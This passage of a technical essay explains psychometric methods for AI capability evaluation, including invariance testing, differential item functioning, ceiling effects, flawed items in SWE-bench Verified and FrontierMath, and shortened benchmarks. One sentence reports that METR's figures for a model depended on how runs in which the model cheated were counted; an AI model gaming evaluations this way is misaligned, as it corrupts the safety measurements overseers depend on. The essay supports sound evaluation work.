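| Configural | Which items depend on which construct | Treating the groups as having the same set of constructs |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Comparing how the construct relates to other variables |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Comparing average scores and average ability |
| Strict | Also the amount of noise | Comparing the spread of scores as well |

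The requirements for the first three forms of invariance follow *Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers* (2017), which tested a questionnaire across countries and income groups. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges for promoting daily water and energy* (2025) gives the same account of what metric and scalar invariance each permit. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) adds the fourth form.

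Suppose that the expected score on a subtask is 40 + 10ξ for small models and 52 + 10ξ for large ones, where ξ is ability. The loadings match, so an extra unit of ability adds 10 points in either group, and an evaluator can compare how fast ability grows with training computation in the two groups. But because the intercepts differ, a small model that scores 62 has an ability of 2.2, while a large model with the same score has an ability of 1.

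The same steps apply to the two-parameter model, in which the log-odds of passing are aθ − ab. The discrimination, a, acts as the loading and −ab acts as the intercept, so metric invariance means equal discriminations, and scalar invariance means equal difficulties as well. The fourth step adds nothing for a single pass-or-fail item, because the probability of passing also determines how much the scores vary.

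Even the early steps can fail. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) gave personality questionnaires to people and to language models simulating those people, and never found equal loadings.

### How much invariance is enough

Sühr and colleagues treat invariance as a necessary condition for valid comparison between populations, but many applied researchers accept a weaker condition. *Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers* did not achieve full scalar invariance, but holds that researchers can still compare average levels of a construct if at least two of its items have the same intercept in both groups. Under this condition, called *partial invariance*, the statistical model gives each of the other items a separate intercept for each group, so their differences don't distort the comparison.

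There is a good argument for the stricter position when people act on raw scores. The invented security battery has a threshold of 135 passes. If 12 of its 150 items are each 25 percentage points more likely to be passed by a large model than by an equally able small one, the large model gains three passes on average, which could raise its score from 133 to 136. An analysis with partial invariance would correct the model's estimated ability, but it wouldn't change the count of 136 or the decision based on it.

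Strict invariance across 150 items would probably never hold. With enough models, an evaluator would find a small difference on nearly every item and would then have to abandon comparisons that the difference barely affects. Partial invariance seems more workable, provided that the decision rule uses estimated ability rather than the raw count. Two matching items would be a very weak basis for comparison, though, because a pass-or-fail item gives little information and the result would depend entirely on having chosen the right two.

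Anchor items, which are assumed to measure the same thing in small and large models, are hard to choose. Suppose half of the battery's items look easier for large models relative to the other half. The first half may favour large models, or the second half may put them at a disadvantage, and the responses fit both explanations equally well. The evaluator needs reasons from outside the response data to trust one half as anchors.

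### Differential item functioning, with a worked example

Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis tests whether an individual item measures the same thing in small and large models. The evaluator matches models from the two groups on ability and checks whether they pass the item equally often. In the Mantel-Haenszel test, a common method, the evaluator sorts models into strata of similar ability, usually by total score, and compares the groups within each stratum.

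Suppose 48 smaller and 27 larger models have taken the security battery, and their results on one item are as follows.

| Ability stratum | Smaller models that pass | Larger models that pass | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 4 of 20 | 2 of 5 | 0.38 |
| Middle | 10 of 20 | 8 of 10 | 0.25 |
| Upper | 6 of 8 | 11 of 12 | 0.27 |

In the middle stratum, 10 smaller models pass and 10 fail, so their odds of passing are 1. Eight larger models pass and two fail, so their odds are 4. Dividing the smaller models' odds by the larger models' gives an odds ratio of 0.25. A ratio of 1 would mean that smaller and larger models of equal ability have the same odds of passing the item. A ratio below 1 means that the larger models have better odds.

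To combine the strata, let A and B be the numbers of smaller models that pass and fail, C and D the same for larger models, and N the total in the stratum. The combined ratio is

Σ(A·D/N) ÷ Σ(B·C/N)

The middle stratum adds 20/30 to the numerator and 80/30 to the denominator. With the other two strata included, the odds ratio is 1.45/5.05, or about 0.29. Without matching, the evaluator would have compared 20 passes out of 48 with 21 out of 27, which gives an odds ratio of 0.20. Part of the raw gap was therefore a real difference in ability.

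Test designers often multiply the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by −2.35 to put it on a scale called delta. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) gives the usual cut-offs, which class DIF as negligible when delta is below 1 in absolute size, moderate from 1 to 1.5, and large above 1.5. A delta of 1 corresponds to one group passing 50% of the time and the other about 39%. The middle stratum alone gives a delta of 3.3, and all three strata together give 2.9, so the item shows large DIF. In the two-parameter model, an odds ratio of 0.25 on an item with a = 1.5 means the item is about 0.9 units easier for larger models.

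A large difference may still be due to chance. If size made no difference, a split as uneven as the one in the middle stratum would occur about a quarter of the time, and one as uneven as the combined result from all 75 models about 8% of the time. An evaluator who tests all 150 items at the conventional 5% level should also expect seven or eight false alarms. To limit false alarms, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, simulate 5,000 sets of responses without DIF. They flag an item only if its statistic exceeds a cut-off derived from the largest value in each simulation.

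The total score used for matching includes the suspect items, so a biased item can put models in the wrong stratum. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) therefore estimate ability, find the items with the least DIF, and estimate ability again from those items alone, for three rounds in all.

### Why an item might favour larger models

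A DIF statistic doesn't identify the cause, and the right response depends on it.

The solution to the item may have leaked into the larger models' training data. To test this, the evaluator can write a new version with different file names and a different vulnerability of the same kind. If the larger models lose their advantage on the new version, memorization is the most likely explanation.

The answer format can also favour some models. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment on multiple-choice questions whose correct answers were evenly distributed across the options. LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%, while GPT-3.5-Turbo favoured C, choosing it 32.3% of the time. An item whose correct answer is C would therefore favour GPT-3.5-Turbo over an equally knowledgeable LLaMA-30B. Rotating the options through every position removes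 most of this advantage but requires running each item several times.

An item with a long input may measure different things in small and large models if they differ in context length, the amount of text that a model can take in at once. If a security item includes a log file that exceeds a small model's limit, the model may fail because it never received the relevant line. The item would then test the small model's context length rather than its log analysis.

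A larger model may also solve the item by a different method. In the security battery, the specialist may have intended the model to exploit a programming error, but a larger model might notice that an administrator reused a password. Its pass would then be weak evidence that it can exploit programming errors. Someone has to read the transcripts to find out which method the model used. But if the decision concerns real intrusions, an attacker could use the reused password too, so the builder might do better to broaden the definition of the construct than to delete the item.

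Finally, DIF may appear because models were matched on too broad a score. Stewart and colleagues tested whether HarmBench measures a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. They analysed 81 models on 398 items and compared the 21 models from OpenAI with the 11 from Anthropic in three bands of estimated refusal ability. A few items showed DIF, but most of it disappeared when they matched models on a narrower score, such as refusal of direct requests or refusal to reproduce copyrighted text, instead of overall refusal. Two models with the same overall score can refuse different kinds of requests, and matching on that score makes the difference look like a fault in the items.

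Their other results support this explanation. With a single ability, the standard two-parameter model assigned an average probability of about 63% to responses it had not seen (a geometric average, calculated from their reported error). A model with separate abilities for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer text and copyright requests assigned about 77%. Stewart and colleagues note that real differences between developers in particular areas could also remain. It therefore makes sense for an evaluator comparing model sizes to check how many abilities a battery measures before blaming individual items.

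### When no small model is as able as the large one

All of these methods need strata that contain both kinds of model. Often no calibration model performs well enough to share a stratum with a frontier model. A and B are then both zero in the frontier model's stratum, so it adds nothing to the numerator or denominator of the Mantel-Haenszel formula. If every stratum adds nothing, the odds ratio is 0/0.

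An item response curve connects the results of small and large models by assumption. Suppose small models that all have one ability level pass an item 10% of the time, large models that all have another level pass it 90% of the time, and the item's discrimination is 1.5. If the item is equally difficult for both groups, the large models are 2.9 units more able. If it is one unit easier for the large models, they are 1.9 units more able. Both accounts predict the same pass rates.

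With more items, an evaluator can detect that one item has become easier relative to the others, as long as each group sometimes passes it and sometimes fails it. The evaluator still can't detect that every item has become easier by the same amount, because easier items and a lower ability would fit the responses as well as unchanged items and a higher ability, as in the earlier example with three items. This ambiguity remains even when the groups overlap, because the evaluator matches models using scores on the same items.

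Breaking the tie requires information from outside the responses, such as anchor items that evaluators have good reason to think are unaffected by model size, or a separate measure of the same skill. Evaluators could also create some overlap in ability by testing early checkpoints of a large model, which may be no more able than a finished small one. This would show whether size matters at low ability, but not how the items work at the finished large model's level, which no small model reaches.

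There are also few frontier models, and models are rarely independent of one another. Sühr and colleagues point out that many of the roughly 4,500 models on one public leaderboard derive from very few pre-trained ones. Didenko and colleagues give a formula from survey research for the resulting loss of information, 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the average number of models in a cluster and ρ (rho) is how similar they are. If 20 large models come from four families of five, with ρ = 0.5, the formula gives 3, so the 20 models provide about as much information as seven independent ones. Didenko and colleagues also warn that with panels of 11 to 20 models, a test with an intended false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of 8% to 12%.

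Stewart and colleagues required at least eight models per developer, so they compared only two developers. They call this a pragmatic rule rather than a validated minimum. They did not estimate separate item values for each group because nobody has shown that such small groups are enough to do so. Few evaluators will have eight models at the level of the newest one.

### The nearest empirical tests

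No published study seems to have run the full sequence of invariance tests, from configural to scalar, with model size as the grouping variable. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, described even the detection of differential item functioning (DIF) between model families as "still nascent". Several studies come close enough to be informative.

Zheng and Yang looked for DIF between the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families on five benchmarks, using 1,823 to 5,000 models per benchmark. They first removed the performance differences that several general abilities could explain, then estimated how much easier or harder each item remained for each family. They then rescored models on the half of the items with the least DIF, keeping the mix of topics and difficulty the same. To avoid circularity, they chose these items using models from one set of owners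 and rescored models from another.

The overall rankings hardly changed, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of comparisons between families reversed. Close comparisons were much less stable. Among pairs of models from different families that scored within one percentage point of each other on MMLU-Pro, 47.1% changed order, compared with 18.5% when the researchers chose the same number of items at random. Three other benchmarks showed a similar excess, but WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, showed none. No family gained consistently. A frontier model usually outscores small models by far more than a point, so DIF of this size would seldom reverse that ranking, but it could easily matter for a model a point or two from a safety threshold.

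#### Separating size from capability

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* includes model size directly. This Oxford thesis analyses the scores of 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. It begins with an ordinary factor model:

B = LF + E

B is the table of scores, F holds each model's unobserved capabilities, L holds the loadings that connect capabilities to subtasks, and E is error. One factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the subtasks shared. The logarithm of the number of parameters explained 47% of the variation in this factor. The thesis argues that such a factor is largely a proxy for model size.

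Its alternative, the *structured capabilities model*, lets size predict the capabilities:

B′ = L[w log n] + E

Here n is the number of parameters, and w sets how strongly each capability depends on n, with some variation that n doesn't explain. B′ is the set of scores after a transformation that allows for an S-shaped relation between capability and score. In this model, three factors replace the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The thesis interprets them as simple counting and parsing, reasoning with some grasp of meaning, and keeping track of several steps, which appear at successively larger parameter counts.

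The evidence for including size is mixed. The S-shaped version without size produced nearly the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the split seems to come mostly from the transformation. Adding size improved two indices that weigh fit against complexity, but made the absolute fit slightly worse. The new model also predicted scores on subtasks left out of the analysis with a smaller average error than a rival method (1.16 against 1.47), but a difference that large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.64).

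The statistical model uses a single set of loadings, L, for AI models with under one billion parameters and those with over 140 billion, so the thesis assumes that the loadings are invariant across sizes and doesn't test this. The slightly worse fit may be a sign that size affects some subtasks directly, rather than through the five capabilities, which would be DIF by size. The overall fit stayed good by the usual standards, so any such effect may be small. Somebody could check this with the same public data by adding direct paths from size to each subtask or by estimating the loadings separately for small and large models.

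#### Translating the items

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* tests which item values stay the same when the test is translated but the models are unchanged. The researchers gave 102 models a set of mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 models a version of MMLU in seven. They estimated item values separately in each language and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if the items have the same order in every language and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated.

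On the mathematics problems, W was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination. Across MMLU subjects, it ranged from 0.42 to 0.64 for difficulty and from 0.13 to 0.32 for discrimination. Items that were hard in English therefore tended to be hard in other languages, but items that separated strong from weak models well in English often did not do so in other languages.

Item difficulty, however, often changed between languages. Compared with English, 48.3% of the mathematics items and 31.8% of the MMLU items showed significant DIF, and among those items the average shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 38 percentage points. The researchers could not assume that a model is equally able in two languages, so they aligned the scales using the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least. If translation made all of those items harder by the same amount, the method would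 not detect it, for the same reason that a uniform shift between small and large models cannot be detected.

These differences affected which items made a good short test. The researchers used 80% of the models to select half of the MMLU items, then checked how well those items ranked the remaining models within the same language. Selecting items by difficulty alone, with the one-parameter model, reproduced the full ranking almost perfectly. Selecting them with the two-parameter model gave a rank correlation of 0.83, and the three-parameter model gave 0.69, about the same as choosing items at random.

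If a change in model size affects items the way translation does, a builder can carry difficulties over to a larger model with some confidence but should distrust discriminations. That would favour the one-parameter model, even though Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that it did not fit their safety benchmarks. But the analogy is loose, because translation changes the items, while moving to the frontier changes the models being tested. All the models in the study had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and the researchers caution that larger ones could change the order of the items.

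### The harness as part of the item

Items can also work differently in two models because the evaluator runs them differently. For tasks with many steps, results depend a lot on the *harness*, the software that passes tasks to the model, carries out the model's actions and manages how much of its earlier work the model can still see.

Suppose a new model completes 60% of a set of long tasks in the standard harness the evaluator uses for every model, and 90% in a harness built by the model's developer, which keeps better track of earlier work. The model is the same in both runs, so the 30-point gap comes from the harness.

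An evaluator who calibrated the items on small models in the standard harness, then tested the new model in the developer's harness, would wrongly attribute those 30 points to ability. For measurement, the harness is part of the item, so changing the harness can change the item's difficulty. Keeping to the standard harness avoids that mistake but, like the token cap described earlier, can still put some models at a disadvantage. This would happen if the developer trained the new model to rely on features that only the developer's harness provides.

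Changes in test conditions tend to affect models' scores more than their rankings. Didenko and colleagues gave twenty models a set of dilemmas about cultural values, varying the topic and the role the model played. Eleven of the models also took the test in Russian and at a second sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. The models stayed in much the same order even when scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. Didenko and colleagues also cite work in which 100 different prompts for MMLU moved scores on a subject by about 10% on average but left the rankings mostly intact. A safety threshold depends on the score itself, so it is more vulnerable to these changes than a ranking is.

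An evaluator can measure the effect by running several calibration models in both harnesses. If the developer's harness raises them all by a similar amount on the ability scale, a single correction may make the old item values usable. If it helps only the most able models, perhaps because weaker ones can't use the extra context, a single correction won't work, and the builder has to re-estimate the item values in the new harness. The comparison is harder when a harness works with only one company's models. The evaluator can then give each model the best harness its developer offers, but must justify treating those harnesses as equally good.

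## Item statistics and shortened batteries when the new model outscores the calibration models

An evaluator may learn little from a strong model's score, even after keeping the harness fixed and finding no items that favour large models. Many item statistics depend on the models tested as well as the item itself, so they change when stronger models take the same item.

### Pass rates and item-total correlations

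An item's pass rate depends on which models take it, as the comparison of MMLU with MMLU-Pro showed. The same is true of its *item-total correlation*, the correlation across models between passing the item and scoring well on the whole battery. Builders often drop items with a low correlation because they do little to distinguish strong models from weak ones.

The table shows results for one item, with a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of 1, in three sets of models. In each set, half the models have the lower ability shown and half have the higher. The last column gives the item's correlation with ability, which the total score on a long battery approximates.

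| Models tested | Abilities (θ) | Pass rate | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | −1 and 0 | 11% | 0.21 |
| Medium | 0.5 and 1.5 | 50% | 0.36 |
| Frontier | 3 and 4 | 97% | 0.11 |

The item is the same in every row, but a builder who keeps only items with a correlation above 0.3 would keep it after testing the medium models and reject it after testing either of the other sets. An item with a difficulty of −0.5 has a correlation of 0.36 among the small models, so a builder who tests those models would prefer it to the harder item. Over hundreds of such choices, the battery fills up with items whose difficulty suits small models.

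The IRT models introduced earlier are supposed to remove this dependence. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) points out that an average score mixes a model's ability with the difficulty of the items it was given, and that IRT separates the two. In principle, an item's difficulty and discrimination are the same whichever models the builder uses to estimate them. But this holds only if the assumed curve has the right shape at abilities where the builder has no data, and if there are enough models to estimate it. Even accurate estimates help little if the items are far too easy for the new model.

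### How precision disappears at the ceiling

The precision of an ability estimate depends on how much each answer reveals. Let x be 1 if the model passes an item and 0 if it fails. In the two-parameter model, the logarithm of the probability of that answer has a slope of a(x − P) as ability θ changes. If the slope is usually near zero, the answer fits many abilities about equally well. The average of the squared slope is the item's *information*:

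I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. With 100 items that all have a = 1.5 and b = 0, P is 0.5 at θ = 0, so each item contributes 2.25 × 0.25 = 0.5625 and the total is 56.25. The standard error is then 1/7.5, or about 0.13. The table shows how these values change as the model improves.

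| Ability (θ) | Chance of passing each item | Expected failures in 100 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 82% | 18 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 95% | 5 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 98.9% | 1.1 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.25 | 1.3 |

Adding more items of the same kind is a poor remedy, because the builder would need about 10,000 of them to measure a model at θ = 4 as precisely as the original 100 measure one at θ = 0. A hundred items with a difficulty of 4 would give the same precision, but the builder would have to place them on the old scale, which is a separate problem. The harder item (b = 1) that the builder rejected based on small-model results gives almost nine times as much information at θ = 3 as the easier one (b = −0.5).

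The standard error of 1.3 is only an approximation, because a model at θ = 4 passes all 100 items about 78% of the time, and the ability that best fits a perfect score is infinite. The evaluator can still set a lower limit on ability, since a model below about θ = 2.3 would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score, but cannot set an upper limit.

Software often hides this by assuming that the new model's ability comes from the same normal distribution as the calibration models' abilities. A perfect score then gives a most probable ability of about 2.7, whether the new model's real ability is 3 or 6. The evaluator could have calculated this number before testing the new model, even though it looks like a measurement.

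Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between models, so it too depends on which models are tested. If the calibration models have abilities centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the reliability of the 100 items is about 0.96. For a group of frontier models with abilities centred on 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5, it is about 0.1. The narrower spread explains little of the drop, because a group with the same spread centred on 0 would still have a reliability of 0.92. Developers comparing two frontier models can't rely on the reliability figure from the calibration study.

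The calculation is symmetrical. A model at θ = −4 fails nearly every item, so its standard error is also 1.3.

### METR's shortage of long tasks

METR measures a model by its *time horizon*, the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. It estimates this from a curve relating the model's success to task length, so length serves as item difficulty. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a human 16 hours or longer, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

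Five tasks leave a model's true success rate on tasks of that kind very uncertain. If it passes three of them, the rate could be anywhere from 15% to 95% (95% confidence interval). Even five passes out of five are compatible with a rate of 55%. The long tasks that would resolve this uncertainty take a lot of work to make, because someone has to write them, check that they are solvable and find out how long a person needs to complete them.

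METR gave only a lower limit, "at least 16 hours", for the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Assumptions about the curve also matter more when there is little data at the top. In March 2026 METR corrected its modelling, which reduced the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. It called its June 2026 figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol not robust, and those figures also depended on how it counted runs in which the model cheated. METR appears to have published no newer estimate by early September. The suite still works for models with horizons of an hour or two, so a developer could use it to check a small model but not to measure how much a new frontier model has improved.

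### Broken items that look hard

An item may be impossible to pass because the stored answer is wrong, the instructions leave out something essential, or the grader rejects correct solutions. If every model fails it, its results look the same as those of a hard item. Suppose 30 small models, all at θ = 0, take an item with a discrimination of 1.5. The chance that all 30 fail is 23% if the item's difficulty is 2, 93% if its difficulty is 4, and 100% if the item is broken. Thirty failures therefore barely help distinguish a very hard item from a broken one. The item-total correlation doesn't help, because it is undefined for an item that every model fails.

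Partly broken items are even harder to notice. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, use a four-parameter model with an upper limit, d, on the chance that even a very able model passes:

P = c + (d − c)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

They call d the item's *feasibility*. The item from the first table has a = 1.5, b = 1, no guessing, and d = 1, so the small models at θ = −1 and θ = 0 pass it about 5% and 18% of the time. A flawed item with a = 1.7, b = 0.33, and d = 0.5 would give the same two pass rates, so no amount of testing at those abilities could distinguish the two items. At θ = 4, however, a model passes the sound item 99% of the time and the flawed one only half the time.

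In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the three benchmarks with the highest average difficulty (TheoremQA, Chinese SimpleQA and GPQA Diamond) also had the lowest estimated feasibility. They may contain more broken items than the other eight, or none of the 12 models in the study may have been good enough to show that the items could be solved.

The same defects lower a strong model's score much more than a weak one's. Suppose five of the 100 items with a = 1.5 and b = 0 mark every correct answer wrong, and the builder has given them the same parameters as the rest. A model at θ = 0 would be expected to pass 47.5 items instead of 50, which lowers its estimated ability by only 0.07, an error the builder could easily miss when testing weak models. A model at θ = 4 would pass about 95 items, and its estimated ability would fall to about 2.

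#### SWE-bench Verified

In the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, a model changes code to solve a real software problem, and the grader runs tests to check whether the change works. The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes an audit that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI examined the 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions.

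That is about 82 problems out of 500. If their tests rejected every correct solution, a model couldn't score above roughly 84% by solving problems correctly. The true cap is uncertain because a flawed test may accept some correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems, so a model might pass a flawed test by reproducing a memorized solution.

OpenAI chose problems that models tended to fail, so the 59.4% isn't an error rate for the whole benchmark. Choosing such problems is a sensible way to find graders that are too strict, but a poor way to find ones that are too lenient, because those pass wrong solutions. An evaluator who corrects only the failures will tend to raise strong models' scores and leave their undeserved passes in place.

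The invented security battery could have the same flaw. Running the specialist's solutions through the grader finds items where it rejects those solutions, but not items where it rejects every other correct solution. Small models seldom solve a hard item in a second way, so the fault may stay hidden until a stronger model does. If eight of the 150 capability items had this fault and the new model used other methods on all eight, it could pass at most 142, one more than the 141 it passed.

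#### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When its hardest level, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. Nobody could have learned much about the remaining problems from the models' failures. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version, which addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4.

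*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected tier and then solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. If a tenth of the answer key had still been wrong, a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored about 90%, and an observer might have concluded that the hardest mathematics was still beyond it. The correction was therefore necessary, but the corrected tier still couldn't separate the best models.

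Before a strong model arrives, a builder can do some of this work by asking two experts to solve each hard item independently, preferably in different ways. This matters most for items that no calibration model solved, because the response data provide no information about them. It is expensive, but a battery may have only a few dozen such items.

### Too few models, and too many alike

Estimating the items' values takes more models than most builders have. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* using simulations, where the true values are known. They took item values and ability distributions from six language-model benchmarks. Across 18,000 conditions, they generated artificial responses under three common IRT models and tried to recover the original values.

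Four estimation tools were used. Marginal maximum likelihood finds the item values that best explain the responses, averaged over an assumed distribution of abilities. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many plausible sets of values instead of one. Variational inference approximates the distribution of plausible values with a simpler one. A pseudo-Siamese estimator uses two neural networks, one for the models and one for the items.

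The classical methods were designed for human tests with far fewer items and could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The faster methods could handle the size but gave unreliable item values and rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities didn't follow a normal distribution. A calibration set with many small models and a handful of frontier ones has both problems, because it has too few models where they matter most and the models' abilities form two clusters.

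*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) gives a conventional recommendation of at least 200 test-takers for the two-parameter model. The study tried it with only 15 language models, and the estimation failed to converge after 333 rounds. Abilities ran from −15.9 to 11.1 and difficulties from −31.9 to 25.2, on a scale where most values normally lie between −3 and 3. The resulting ranking of the language models still correlated at 0.986 with the original ranking. A plausible ranking is therefore poor evidence that the item values are good enough to carry over to a new model.

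Zhou and colleagues had even less data per item, estimating four values for each of 41,871 items from the responses of 12 models. Their neural method predicted held-out responses correctly 80% of the time, against about 72% for the traditional methods. They also re-estimated the values from random subsets of the items and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.95 with the original estimates. But these re-estimates used the same 12 models, so they don't show whether the values would hold for the same items with different models, which a builder needs to know before using them on a stronger model.

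Large public datasets don't fully solve the problem. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) uses 1,000 leaderboard entries for open-weight models to estimate item values for MMLU's 14,042 questions. The entries contain only 869 distinct checkpoints and 50 combinations of base family and size. According to the paper, this is harmless for the item values, though not for statistics that count models. That seems too optimistic if the values are to hold for a new family. If the entries formed 50 equal groups with a similarity of 0.5 within each group, they would provide about as much information as 95 independent models, by the survey-research formula given earlier for clusters of related models. The 192 models in the safety study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are closer to the conventional minimum than most collections, but they are related too.

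Jiang and colleagues' results suggest checking the chosen tool before any transfer. The builder can use known item values to simulate responses from a set of models that matches the real calibration set in number and clustering, then see whether the tool recovers those values. If it doesn't, the one-parameter model or a plain count of passes may be safer, even if it fits the real data less well.

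### How shortened batteries work

*tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) reports that evaluating a single model on the HELM collection can take more than 4,000 GPU hours or cost over $10,000 through a commercial API. Developers also want scores for many checkpoints and prompts. Several groups have therefore tried to choose a few items whose results predict the score on the full benchmark.

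Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023), in *Anchor Points*, start from the observation that models' answers to different questions are often correlated. If models that are confident in the right answer to one question are usually confident in the right answer to another, asking both is partly redundant. They measure these correlations across at least ten source models, sort the questions into clusters, and keep the most central question in each. The kept question, or *anchor point*, has a weight equal to the share of the benchmark in its cluster. (These are unrelated to the anchor items used to put scores on a common scale.)

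Suppose three anchor points represent 50%, 30% and 20% of a benchmark, and a new model gives the correct answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. Its weighted score is 0.67. In one test on 872 movie-review sentences, 30 anchor points were enough to predict whether Falcon-7B would classify each remaining sentence as positive or negative, and 92% of the predictions matched its actual answers. Vivek and colleagues say the method relies on the new model showing the same correlations as the source models, which doesn't always happen. Correlations from BERT models, an older family of language models, carried over badly to other families.

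Maia Polo and colleagues cluster items by their estimated IRT values instead. Their IRT model gives each language model several abilities, so an item's values describe which abilities it needs as well as how hard it is. They reduced MMLU from about 14,000 questions to 100 and predicted the scores of models released over three weeks with an average error of 1.9 percentage points. Those models were newer than the source models, but not necessarily beyond their range of ability.

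Their first estimator, *p-IRT*, estimates the new model's ability from its answers to the chosen items, with the item values held fixed as before. It then predicts the chance of success on every item the model didn't take and combines these predictions with the actual answers to produce the final score. If the item values don't hold for the new model, the predictions will be wrong, however many there are.

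The second estimator, *gp-IRT*, hedges against this by mixing the p-IRT score with a direct average of the answers. For a randomly drawn subset, the weight on the direct average is

λ = B²/(σ²/n + B²)

B is the estimated bias of the IRT prediction, σ² is the average variance of the item scores, and n is the number of items taken. With σ² = 0.2, n = 100 and an estimated bias of 2 percentage points, the direct average gets a weight of 17%. If the true bias is 10 points, the direct average should get 83%.

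Maia Polo and colleagues estimate the bias in the IRT predictions by fitting the IRT model to half of the source models and testing it on the other half. This can't reveal a bias that appears only in stronger models. If there is one, the method would keep relying on the IRT predictions when it should rely on the new model's own answers.

### Predicting strong models from weak ones

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) reports the largest direct test of this problem. It compares 11 methods for predicting a target model's score on a whole benchmark from its results on only 50 items. The test covers 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models per benchmark, and the methods could also use the source models' results on every item.

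In the easier condition, Zhang and colleagues picked 75% of the models at random as sources and used the rest as targets. In the harder condition, the sources were the weakest 50% of models and the targets were the strongest 30%, which is closer to testing a new frontier model. They repeated each experiment 100 times. The table gives the average distance between predicted and true scores, in percentage points.

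| Method | How it estimates the score | Similar models, 50 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-Sampling | Average of a random subset | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random-Sampling-Learn | Regression on a random subset | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Random-Search-Learn | The same, keeping the best of 10,000 subsets | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Lasso | Regression that keeps only a few items | 3.6 | 16.6 | 14.6 |
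| Double-Optimize | Chooses items and regression weights together | 3.0 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| PCA | Fills in missing answers from a few common patterns | 3.7 | 14.9 | 9.3 |
| Anchor-Points-Weighted | Weighted average of anchor points | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Anchor-Points-Predictor | Regression on anchor points | 3.6 | 13.4 | 11.2 |
| P-IRT | Actual answers plus IRT predictions | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| GP-IRT | P-IRT mixed with weighted anchor points | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
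| AIPW | Random average with a correction | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Random-Search-Learn was the best method when source and target models were similar, with an error of 2.7 points. For stronger models, its error was 12.8 points, nearly three times that of random sampling, and it did worse than random sampling on all 19 benchmarks. An error of 12.8 points on the security battery's 150 capability items would be about 19 items.

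The random average's error hardly changed because the method doesn't use the source models. For a model whose true score is 80%, the average of 50 random items has a standard error of 5.7 points, or a typical error of about 4.5 points, whether or not any earlier model was that strong.

Adding items does little to reduce the regression methods' error. Going from 50 to 200 items cuts the random average's error by more than half, from 4.6 to 2.0, but cuts Random-Search-Learn's only from 12.8 to 11.1. Most of Random-Search-Learn's error is therefore bias, a miss in a consistent direction, rather than chance variation in which items were chosen.

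A simplified example shows where such a bias can come from. Suppose the source models have true scores that average 40%, with a standard deviation of 8.5 points, and a 50-item subset adds random error of about 7 points. The best prediction for another model of this kind then lies about 60% of the way from 40% to its subset score. If the model scores 46% on the subset, its predicted score is 43.6%. Under the same rule, a frontier model that scores 80% gets a prediction of 64%, even if its true score is 80%, because the rule pulls predictions towards the weaker models' average.

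In a test of dangerous capability, underestimating a model is worse than overestimating it. If the prediction method was calibrated only on models below a threshold, a developer could wrongly conclude that a new model is also safely below it.

#### Similarity as well as strength

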